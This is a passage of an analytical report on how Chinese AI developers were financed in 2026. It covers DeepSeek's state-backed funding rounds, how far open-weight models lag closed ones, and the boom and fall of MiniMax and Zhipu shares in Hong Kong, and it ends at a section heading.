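DeepSeek's fundraising later in 2026 is a better test of how far the state would go in backing a model developer. The Hangzhou company had run for three years on the hedge-fund wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In May, Caixin reported that the third phase of the Big Fund had been invited to invest, and there was speculation that it would lead the round. Investing in DeepSeek would have been a notable change for a fund devoted to chipmaking.

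The chip shortage did not draw in state money. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that DeepSeek had raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion, including some 20 billion from its founder, Liang. Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund contributed only 1 billion, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*.

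The fund nevertheless got better terms than anyone else outside the company. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, accept a five-year lock-up and give up voting rights, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. In return they got access to financial information and a preferential right to join later rounds. The national AI fund bought its stake directly, kept its voting rights and avoided the lock-up. Its billion yuan bought only about a quarter of one percent of the company, so its votes can hardly matter much. But the exception suggests that DeepSeek, or the government, valued having the fund as a shareholder more than the money it invested.

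The state's share grew considerably in the second round, which closed in October. The figures below come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state-owned investors | 2% | 27% |
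| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Monolith, a Beijing venture firm | 3 billion yuan | 7.5 billion yuan |

State-owned investors put about 28 billion yuan into the second round, bringing their share of the two rounds combined to 19%. The largest were China Mobile, a telecoms company, and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities. Each provided about 7.7% of the round, or 8 billion yuan, according to the registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life also took part. So did two companies at the center of the chip shortage, SMIC and CXMT, though they have not disclosed how much they invested.

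The Big Fund is not among the named investors in either round, though a little of its money may have reached DeepSeek through the national AI fund.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 while DeepSeek was still raising its second round, forecast that state-led investment would stay focused on chips rather than on the leading model developers. That still looks right for the funds that carry out industrial policy. The national AI fund put the same amount into both rounds, and its total of 2 billion yuan is far less than the 344 billion of the Big Fund's third phase. The increase in state investment came from state-owned companies, for which Rhodium's forecast is less useful.

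It is debatable whether those companies were carrying out policy. China Mobile and China Telecom sell computing services and could profit from a close relationship with DeepSeek, while a brokerage or an insurer may simply have wanted shares in a company whose value was rising quickly. But Boullenois and colleagues find that Beijing is bringing political goals back into the decisions of banks and state-owned enterprises. The companies most likely had both commercial and political reasons to invest. Even so, private investors and Liang provided about four-fifths of the money in the two rounds.

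DeepSeek's reasons for raising the money also had little to do with state policy. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, argues that American pressure is feeding the Chinese funding boom. The evidence, from The Information, is that Liang changed his mind about outside money after Anthropic previewed Mythos, a very capable model, in April, because he concluded that matching it would take much more data and compute. That shows the effect of a strong competitor more than the effect of export controls.

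The shortage increased the amount of money DeepSeek needed. During the four months of the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because of the higher prices and partly to have reserves in case the AI boom ended. Scarce chips can therefore draw in money without any government decision, because developers have to pay more for the same compute. Part of a record funding round may reflect higher prices rather than more computing power.

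### The data center plan

The state could become a far larger source of money for compute. In 2026 the Chinese authorities were reportedly considering a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan over five years in a national network of AI data centers. The details were still unsettled in late summer, according to Lee in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. This money is therefore even further from being spent than what the guidance funds have committed.

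If the plan went ahead in full, spending would average 400 billion yuan a year. Rhodium Group expects 13 large Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2026. The two sums could overlap, because the 13 include three state-owned telecoms companies that would be obvious candidates to build such a network.

China's recent experience with data centers is a reason for caution. Local governments and companies proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the resulting facilities have stood idle or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Wang, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Beijing has since tightened approval for new ones. Lee objects that state capital can pay for a data center but cannot guarantee that customers will pay to use it. It also cannot guarantee that Huawei or Nvidia will have enough chips to fill the center.

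## The view that investors were backing companies able to grow with few chips

The fund managers who bought Zhipu and MiniMax shares in January 2026 were mostly looking for a profit. The case for buying was that a Chinese company could train a good model with few chips, sell it cheaply around the world and grow quickly, even if it could never buy as much compute as OpenAI.

### What DeepSeek changed

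In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. With R1 and the earlier V3, the company "reset the whole AI conversation" (Fortune, 2026). *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) describes DeepSeek as under-resourced by Silicon Valley standards, which is why its models mattered so much to investors. If a company like that could come close to the US leaders, export controls looked less damaging to Chinese AI, and US companies' huge spending on chips looked less certain to keep them ahead.

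US technology shares fell sharply on the news, while Chinese ones rose. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares gained 46% between January 13 and February 12, 2025, compared with 25% for the Hang Seng Tech Index, according to Fortune (2025). Andy Wong, an investment director at Solomons Group, called DeepSeek a "new AI-related catalyst for Chinese tech stocks" in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). He preferred Alibaba because its earnings growth prospects were more tangible. DeepSeek was not taking outside money at the time, so investors who admired it had to invest in other companies.

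The entrepreneur Wang Qian also noticed the change. In a discussion that Alibaba Cloud published in January 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, he recalled that people had questioned whether anyone should attempt such work in China at all. He said those doubts had largely gone, although China was still behind in computing power and chips.

### Cheap models and foreign users

By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and their developers competed on price. Wang estimates that this competition cut the price of using a model by more than 90%. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), nearly five times as many as in all of 2024.

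Most leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable chips can download and run the model. In February 2026 Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between many companies' models. A month later Chinese open-weight models overtook US ones on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, with about 41% of downloads. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) puts the Chinese share of token traffic at 1.2% in 2024 and more than half by summer 2026.

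Investors in January could not have known these figures, but they could see the trend. MiniMax had 27.6 million monthly users and 1.8 million paying users by September 2025, and its Talkie app had briefly been among the five most downloaded entertainment apps in the United States. Revenue at both MiniMax and Zhipu more than doubled in 2025, though from a very small base.

The usage figures make the Chinese developers look stronger than they were. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, and its data leaves out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Tokens from Chinese models are also much cheaper, so half the tokens can bring in far less than half the revenue. Some of the people Caixin interviewed warned against valuing companies by token volume for this reason.

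Open weights let a developer with few chips gain users without needing more compute, because users abroad can run the model on their own chips or on those of a foreign cloud company. But the developer may earn nothing from these users, and the cloud company that hosts the model can charge them for access.

### Scarce shares, US prices and a way to sell

Investors who found this case convincing had few companies to choose from. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private in January, and Alibaba's and Tencent's AI models were part of much larger businesses. This scarcity added to the excitement about the new listings, and an investment manager at Fosun Asset Management told Caixin that it also made them hard to value.

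The brokerage Citic Securities valued MiniMax by comparing it with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and Anthropic $900 billion, and Caixin found investors increasingly willing to pay for the chance that an AI company would become part of the world's infrastructure, whatever its current profits. Even a small chance of reaching such a valuation can justify a high price. A 2% chance of becoming as valuable as OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion, ignoring the years of waiting, and Moonshot was seeking a valuation of about $18 billion in May. But OpenAI and Anthropic reached their size with amounts of compute that no Chinese developer could buy, which weakens this reasoning.

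Hong Kong's stock market let investors turn their gains into cash. *China Tech Is Back* (Malik, 2026) reports that 119 companies raised nearly $34 billion through new listings there in 2025. That put the city first in the world for the first time since 2019, according to a headline on Fortune's *hong kong stock exchange* page. The prospect of a listing also made private companies more attractive to back.

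The clauses that let venture investors demand their money back can apply when a company fails to list by a deadline, and Wang reports that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. A founder with such a contract therefore had good reason to list while the market was open, whether or not the company had enough chips.

### Alibaba's share price

The Times figure of 94% for the rise in Alibaba's shares looks too high for the calendar year 2025. The US-listed shares ended December up 74% from a year earlier, according to Trading Economics' *Alibaba Stock Price Hits 16-week Low* (2025), and Malik gives 73%. The Hong Kong shares closed at HK$174 on September 24, about double their price at the start of the year, but had fallen to about HK$143 by the end of December. The Times may have measured to a different date.

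Part of Alibaba's rise was a recovery from years out of favor, after Beijing's crackdown on internet companies and weak consumer spending following the pandemic. The Hang Seng Index also rose 27.8% and its technology index 23.5%, according to Zhitong Finance's *The Hang Seng Index rose 27.8% in 2025* (2025), which credits record investment from mainland China and interest rate cuts as well as hopes for AI. The technology index's gain was about a third of Alibaba's.

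Much of the rest came from AI, most clearly on two days in September. On September 1 the shares jumped more than 19% after Alibaba reported that cloud revenue had grown 26% and revenue from AI products had more than doubled (Hsu and Ding, 2025, *Alibaba gains $50 billion value after AI progress fuels rally*). Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, said parts of Chinese technology were growing again, "driven not by hype, but by real revenue growth in AI and cloud". Analysts at Morgan Stanley wrote that Alibaba had "China’s best AI enabler thesis", meaning that it could profit by supplying what other companies need to use AI.

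The second jump, of 9.2%, came on September 24. Alibaba presented its largest Qwen model yet and promised to spend more on AI, according to Yicai's *Alibaba’s Stock Jumps After Chinese Tech Titan Shares AI Advances*. The company already planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, according to *Alibaba and other Chinese tech*, an investors' forum thread. Investors seem to have taken the heavy spending as a sign of strong demand. Together the two jumps raised the share price by about 30%.

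Alibaba also designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, which made it look less dependent on Nvidia than companies that only develop models. It is hard to say how much that added to the share price.

Analysts also credited the shopping business. In *Alibaba*, Morningstar raised its estimate of the company's value by 17%, partly because of cloud growth and partly because a new marketing tool was bringing in more money from merchants. JPMorgan attributed the rally to the cloud business and to management's clear plans for food delivery and fast shopping, according to Kaohoon International's *JPMorgan Raises Alibaba Target Price to $245 on Strong Cloud Performance*. AI was probably the largest cause of the 2025 rise, but the general recovery and the shopping business may together have contributed about as much.

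The gain did not last, although the AI business kept growing. In the quarter to September 2026, revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% to 61 billion yuan, twice the growth rate that had excited investors a year earlier. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. Yet China Fund News reported a share price of HK$82.3 on November 20, almost the same as at the start of 2025. Investors who held on lost that year's gain, even though they had been right about the growth of the cloud business.

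### The meeting at Tsinghua

On January 10, 2026, two days after Zhipu's listing, the company and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing with some of the best-known people in Chinese AI. The Times described the executives there as bullish but held back by a lack of chips. The translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* shows they disagreed quite a lot.

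Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, told the moderator he thought the chances were quite high that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. He argued that Chinese teams could quickly copy whatever others had shown to be possible, then improve on it with "very few GPUs and very high efficiency" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells). This is close to the commercial case for investing in Chinese AI companies. But he named chip production, especially lithography, as one of the main bottlenecks, along with software. He also thought that businesses in China were less willing to pay for AI and that too few researchers would take on risky new ideas.

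Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models and was much more cautious. He put the chance at 20% and called that "already very optimistic". The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported his answer as less than 20%. Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute. He said US companies used much of theirs for research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

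Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Chinese developers were doing well among open models, but most of the best American models were closed, so success there could give a false impression. The warning is more credible because Zhipu had just sold shares to the public and had good reason to sound confident.

One analyst suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). That would give them a reason to exaggerate the shortage, though Lin's complaint fits what outsiders were seeing. Paul Triolo, a consultant at Albright Stonebridge, said that Chinese developers who turned to domestic chips "can’t get the volume", in an article carried by Egypt Independent.

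### How far behind the models were

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones on most measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day an open-weight model with the same score was released. The scores came from an index that combines many tests on a scale that stays the same over time.

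| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, and was closer to the leaders than R1 had been when it changed many investors' minds. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, so Moonshot led in open-weight models by about three months. Raschka notes that US companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

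Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking and computer security, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The same comparison found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, which contradicts Raschka's figures and shows how much the measured gap depends on the index.

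Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers some of the best evidence in the investors' favor. It measures models by the longest task they can complete, in hours of human work. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. In September the best open model was three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

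A lag of a few months matters more to some customers than to others. A company that wants to sort emails or summarize documents can save money by using a slightly older model. For harder work, many customers pay extra for the most capable model they can get. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". Chinese developers could therefore have a good business without ever leading, but it would be smaller and less profitable than investors expect when they value these companies by comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic.

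### Why efficient companies still need chips

The main objection to the commercial case is that a company that gets more out of each chip can still need more chips. Suppose a developer halves the compute it needs to answer each question. Its chips can now serve twice as many customers, and it can cut its prices. If the lower prices triple demand, it needs 50 percent more chips than before.

Usage in China grew faster than that. In the first half of 2025, public clouds processed tokens at nearly ten times the average rate of 2024, so even a tenfold improvement in efficiency would barely have kept the need for chips from growing. Zhipu ran short of compute a month after its listing, when demand rose.

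Efficiency also gives companies little protection against rivals with more chips. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and US companies can use those methods on far more hardware. Lin thought scarcity had the one advantage of forcing his team to fit its software closely to its machines, while richer companies wasted chips on training runs that led nowhere. That may help Chinese companies stay close behind, but it does little to enable the research Lin said his team lacked the compute to do. Yap argues that closing the remaining gap increasingly depends on having more computing capacity.

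The companies themselves have kept buying. In May 2026 Alibaba reported its first operating loss since 2021, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it would probably spend "far, far" more than planned, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reported that Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier and pushed free cash flow further below zero. Even DeepSeek, which had persuaded investors that a company could do a great deal with few resources, turned to outside investors in 2026 because it needed more compute.

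## The view that prices had run ahead of the businesses

A company can grow quickly and still be a poor investment if its shares cost too much. Skeptics could accept that Chinese developers had good models, but they objected that investors were paying for growth that might take years, and that some were buying only because they expected to resell at a higher price.

In an interview with Wang, a venture capitalist compared the market to a Chinese children's game in which players pass a flower around while someone beats a drum. Whoever holds the flower when the drumming stops loses. In the comparison, the flower is an overpriced AI company, and the drumming stops when new money runs out. Chinese financiers who fear a bubble also point to the roughly 80,000 AI companies that closed or gave up their registration in two years. That number is weak evidence about Zhipu or MiniMax, since few of them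 can have been serious model developers.

### Why investors crowded into the same companies

Wang attributes much of the crowding to the local officials who distribute state money. They soon change posts and need quick results, so a sector that Beijing has already named is a safe choice for them. Private investors and founders then follow.

Humanoid robots are a good example. In November 2023 China's industry ministry described them as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities then drew up their own plans and set up funds, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers. In the first nine months of 2025, startups working on robots and other AI-controlled machines raised about 50 billion yuan, roughly five times what Zhipu and MiniMax raised in January 2026. Unitree, a robot maker founded in 2016, had been little known for years. It raised nearly a billion yuan soon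 after the ministry's announcement, and later sought a valuation of 42 billion yuan in a stock market listing.

Contracts add to the pressure, because more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include clauses that let investors demand their money back with interest. Suppose a fund pays 100 million yuan for a tenth of a startup and can demand its money back if the startup has not listed within five years. On paper, the deal values the company at a billion yuan. But the fund paid partly for the guarantee, so it probably thinks the shares alone are worth less.

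Funds have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively, pursuing founders' personal assets and having those who cannot pay put on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives funds only six months to act after a company misses its target, which encourages each fund to demand its money before the others do. The guarantee may still be worth little, because a startup that has spent its cash on compute has no money left to pay investors.

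The same rush produced the data centers running at 20% to 30% of capacity, even though the country was short of compute. Many of the projects were outside the western provinces designated in the national plan, and a data center with few chips, or old ones, is of little use to a company training a large model. Dozens of companies also used good chips to train nearly identical models, which Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

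Wang's account fits startups better than the largest deals. Foreign and private investors bought many of the shares sold in January, and DeepSeek's investors accepted a long lock-up rather than demanding a quick exit.

### The comparison with electric cars

In Wang's view, investors can lose most of this money and China can still end up with a strong industry, as happened with electric cars. About 500 electric car ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to licenses. Roughly 400 of them closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors had cut their costs so far in a price war that they could compete abroad, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang considers this system largely inefficient at earning returns but "remarkably effective" at industrializing a technology.

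AI has partly followed the same pattern, with its own price war and growing use abroad. By May 2026, the field of independent developers had narrowed to five leading startups, according to Caixin.

But BYD, the eventual leader, dates from 1995 and was selling electric cars before the wave of new ventures. If AI follows the same pattern, an established company such as Alibaba or ByteDance could win, and Zhipu's shareholders would gain nothing from that.

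Chips are a more serious difference. Chinese carmakers could get batteries and most other parts at home, so they could build more cars than the market needed and drive down the cost of each one. Chinese AI developers cannot expand their compute this way because Chinese factories make so few advanced chips. A price war between developers brings in more users, which increases their need for compute that is already in short supply. Foreign buyers also have to pay for a Chinese car, while anyone can download an open-weight model for free.

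Chipmaking is a less encouraging precedent. After more than a decade of state money, Chinese firms still make only a small fraction of the world's AI chips. Wasteful investment can build an industry, as it did with electric cars, but state money does not reliably have that effect. Even if Wang is right about AI, the skeptics could also be right that prices are too high, just as people who invested in one of the 400 failed carmakers overpaid even though BYD succeeded.

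### How much the companies were losing

Zhipu lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million, or about 9.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue, according to Caixin's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026). MiniMax lost even more relative to its revenue. Its 2025 loss was $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, or nearly $24 for every dollar of revenue, according to 刘's Yicai article *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026).

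Most of MiniMax's loss came from an accounting rule. Startups usually sell their early investors preferred shares, which often include the right to make the company buy them back. Because of that right, accountants may treat the shares as a debt of the company. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the preferred shares, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. For example, if the shares are worth $1 billion in January and $2.5 billion in December, the company reports a loss of $1.5 billion on them, although it has not spent any of that money. After a listing, preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones and these losses stop.

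Without such changes, MiniMax lost about $250 million that it actually spent in 2025, or $3.20 for every dollar of revenue. Its consumer apps brought in two-thirds of its revenue at a gross margin of 4.7%, according to 胡's Tencent News article *解禁首日大跌，MiniMax从4100亿跌回现实* (2026). About $95 of every $100 the apps brought in went on providing the service, much of it presumably on compute. The business that sells developers and companies access to MiniMax's models had a gross margin of 69%, but only half as much revenue. Together, the two businesses made about $20 million in gross profit, while MiniMax spent $253 million on research.

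Growth had done little to change this by the summer of 2026. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of the year was nearly four times that of a year earlier, but its net loss was $358 million, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). The company was still losing about $3 for every dollar of revenue, though the loss may include a final accounting charge from before the listing.

Zhipu's 2024 loss may also include accounting changes, but most of its losses were probably real, because its research spending in 2025 was several times its revenue.

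### What investors paid for the revenue

At the beginning of June 2026, MiniMax was worth about HK$263.5 billion, or $33.6 billion, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. That was about 425 times its 2025 revenue of $79 million.

Any fast-growing company looks expensive when its price is compared with the previous year's revenue. For MiniMax's price-to-revenue multiple to fall to 20 at the same share price, the company would need revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, 21 times what it had in 2025. If revenue kept growing by 159% a year, as it did in 2025, that would take a little over three years. An investor could reasonably believe in such growth. But MiniMax would have to serve far more customers, which would require much more compute, and compute was scarce in China.

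The Chinese companies still look expensive when their market value is compared with annualized recurring revenue (ARR), which takes recent growth into account. In May Caixin found that MiniMax and Zhipu were trading at more than 100 times their ARR, compared with 20 to 30 times for Anthropic. Anthropic's ARR had passed $40 billion, so its $900 billion valuation was about 22 times its ARR.

Private investors were paying similar prices. In August the Chinese research newsletter 未尽研究 estimated in *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot had a combined ARR of just over $2 billion. Their combined value was $188 billion, about 90 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion in ARR.

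ARR can also overstate a company's revenue. Bank of America put MiniMax's ARR at $400 million in April, according to 胡. At that pace, MiniMax would have taken in $100 million between April and June. Its revenue for the first half was only $117 million, and a good part of that should have come in the first three months. Either sales slowed after April or the estimate was too high.

Investors who bought at the listing price in January paid much less than those who bought in June. MiniMax had 314 million shares and Zhipu 446 million (Chan, 2026, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*), so each company was worth about HK$52 billion ($6.6 billion) at its listing price. That was 84 times 2025 revenue for MiniMax and roughly 65 times for Zhipu. These multiples were high for companies losing so much money, but MiniMax's was a fifth of its June level.

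### The rise to the peaks

The table gives share prices in Hong Kong dollars. The June 9 prices come from 鞭牛士's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026), the record highs and October lows from 证券时报, and the November prices from 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026).

| 2026 | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price, January | 165 | 116.20 |
| Close on first day of trading | 345 | About 132 |
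| MiniMax's record, March 18 | 1,330 | – |
| June 9 | 464.40 | 1,136 |
| Zhipu's record, later in June | – | 2,980 |
| Price of new shares sold in July | 268 | 1,588 |
| Low on October 22 | 159.10 | 447 |
| November 27 | 111.20 | 350.40 |

Neither company seems to have split its shares, which would have made its early and late prices impossible to compare. 智通财经's *智谱(02513)拟配售最多2196.5万股新H股及发行本金总额为201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026) gives details of a September share sale which imply that Zhipu then had about 465 million shares. That matches the 446 million it had in early July plus the 20 million it had sold since. Its share price fell too little after the September sale to suggest a later split. MiniMax's market value on October 22 implies about 350 million shares, which also matches its July total plus new shares.

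The shares rose so far partly because so few were available to buy. Early and cornerstone investors could not sell for six months, which left about 17 million MiniMax shares, or 5.4% of the company, free to trade. At the March record, MiniMax was worth about HK$417 billion, but its freely tradable shares were worth only HK$23 billion. A modest amount of buying could therefore add tens of billions of Hong Kong dollars to the company's value. Even less of Zhipu's stock was in circulation, about 3% to 4%.

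Zhipu's share price was especially erratic. It touched HK$1,993 on May 29, and over the next two weeks Zhipu and MiniMax shares both lost nearly half their value, as 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reported. Zhipu's price then more than doubled to a record before the end of June, which valued the company at HK$1.3 trillion, about 1,600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors could have learned little about the business in a month that would justify such swings.

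Investors had some reason to prefer Zhipu to MiniMax. Zhipu sold mainly to businesses, and in the first quarter of 2026 it raised the price of access to its models by 83% while use still grew by 400%. MiniMax had more trouble with prices. When it released its M3 model on June 1, it changed how it charged for some coding plans, and one developer calculated that heavy use would now cost 175 yuan instead of 49. The shares fell more than 15% that day. The multiple of 425 is based on a value of $33.6 billion for MiniMax, which had fallen to less than $19 billion by June 9.

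### The July lock-up expiry

On July 8, the lock-up ended for 25.7 million Zhipu shares, 5.76% of the company. Zhipu's share price rose 13% that day, according to 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026). The next day, the lock-up ended for 146 million MiniMax shares, 46% of the company, and MiniMax's share price fell 18%. Two trading days later, it was HK$222.60, down almost 40% since the lock-up ended.

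The number of shares explains part of the difference. MiniMax's tradable stock grew more than ninefold overnight. 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) explained that the sellers were also different. At Zhipu, only cornerstone investors became free to sell, and those who owned nearly 70% of the newly released shares had said they would hold them for the long term. At MiniMax, some investors from before the listing could sell too, and they had presumably paid far less. Mainland Chinese investors had also been able to buy Zhipu shares through a link between the stock exchanges since June 8, while MiniMax did not yet qualify.

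Yet relatively few of the old shareholders seem to have sold on the first day. The five brokers with the largest net sales of MiniMax together sold about 4 million shares, less than 3% of the shares released. Fear of later sales may have hurt the share price more than the first-day sales did. MiniMax also announced on July 10 that it would sell new shares at HK$268, 10% below the last closing price.

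Investors had known the expiry date since January, and by the evening before, MiniMax's shares had already fallen 73% from their March record. Some of that fall may have come from shareholders selling early to avoid the rush. The reaction to M3 probably contributed too. On July 6 the bank Citi cut its target price from HK$1,330 to HK$533, citing doubts about whether MiniMax would keep its users and how it would earn money from them.

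Zhipu benefited from its high share price. On July 9 it announced the sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each for HK$31.4 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱：按配售价每股配售股份1,588港元配售新H股* (2026). This was more than six times what its listing had raised, for fewer than half as many shares. By November 27 the buyers of these new shares had lost 78%. Overpriced shares can therefore help pay for compute, at the expense of the people who buy them.

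### The autumn fall

On October 22 MiniMax's shares fell below their listing price for the first time. 凤凰网's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) attributed the fall to high costs, a disappointing new model released three days earlier, and price cuts by Chinese rivals as well as by OpenAI and Anthropic. These are problems with MiniMax's business, but Zhipu's shares also fell by almost 10% that morning, even though Zhipu had successfully raised its prices.

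AI-related shares were falling around the world. On November 13, Zhipu dropped more than 10% to a new low. *港股持续低迷 恒科跌超3% 智谱又创新低了！* (曾, 2026) linked that day's falls in Hong Kong suppliers of AI hardware to a slump in AI shares abroad. *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by late November the Hang Seng Tech Index had lost 38% since the start of the year. Three Chinese technology indexes had together lost about $1.7 trillion since the end of June. Faisal cited weak company results and the cost of US chip controls.

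Shares sold during the boom did badly almost regardless of what the companies made. Of the ten Hong Kong listings worth more than $1 billion in 2026, eight were trading below their offer prices, according to China Money Network's *China Market Weakness Puts Hong Kong’s Biggest Stock Listings Underwater* (2026). Maxence Visseau, an investment manager in Dubai, said they had been "priced for the peak of the cycle". Investors also had a new alternative to Zhipu and MiniMax, which had been among the few model developers whose shares the public could buy. Anthropic listed in November at a value of nearly $1.5 trillion, according to a headline carried on 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026).

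Between March and July, MiniMax lost most of its value while Zhipu rose to a record high, so the market as a whole cannot explain MiniMax's fall. In the five weeks after October 22, MiniMax fell by about 41% and Zhipu by about 34%. The two companies sell different products to different customers, so the worldwide fall was probably the main cause of these similar declines.

Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu both jumped more than 18% on November 27, after China's cabinet promised to support the market. MiniMax reached about HK$111, a third below its listing price, and Zhipu reached about HK$350, three times its listing price. Both rose again in early December, when MiniMax gained as much as 48% in one morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

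### What January's buyers could have known

A fall in price does not prove that the earlier price was irrational. Suppose a share has a 10% chance of being worth HK$1,000 in a few years and a 90% chance of being worth HK$75. Its expected value is HK$167.50, so HK$165 is a fair price, even though a buyer has a 90% chance of losing more than half their money. MiniMax's investors were making roughly this kind of bet.

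Investors' results also depended on what they paid and when they sold. Small investors who got MiniMax shares at the listing price of HK$165 could double their money on the first day, while people who bought from them at that day's close had lost 68% by November 27. Cornerstone investors had to wait until July to sell, but MiniMax was then still 80% above its listing price, and Zhipu was selling new shares at nearly 14 times its own listing price. On November 26, the day before the rally, investors who had paid the listing price for MiniMax and held on were down about 43%, only slightly more than the Hang Seng Tech Index had lost that year.

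The rush for shares is better evidence of speculation in January. About 420,000 small investors applied for MiniMax stock, requesting 1,848 times the amount set aside for them. Many probably hoped for a quick profit on the first day. The institutions that bought at the listing price had a more reasonable case, because they paid 84 times revenue for a company whose sales were more than doubling every year. The prices of the following months are much harder to defend, when MiniMax rose to eight times its listing price and Zhipu to more than 25 times its own.

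On November 27 MiniMax was worth about $5 billion, or 21 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Investors had valued Anthropic at a similar multiple of ARR in May. To be worth its January value of $6.6 billion at that multiple, MiniMax needed to quadruple its 2025 revenue, but its annualized revenue had almost tripled.

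## The view that Chinese AI was short of money too

Chinese companies raised far more money in early 2026 than a year earlier, but US companies raised and spent several times more than Chinese ones. By the summer, China's largest cloud companies were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. The large number of small investors who applied for Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares is therefore a poor guide to how much money Chinese AI had as a whole. On this view, a Chinese company that found enough chips would soon have had trouble paying for them.

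### How much investors put in
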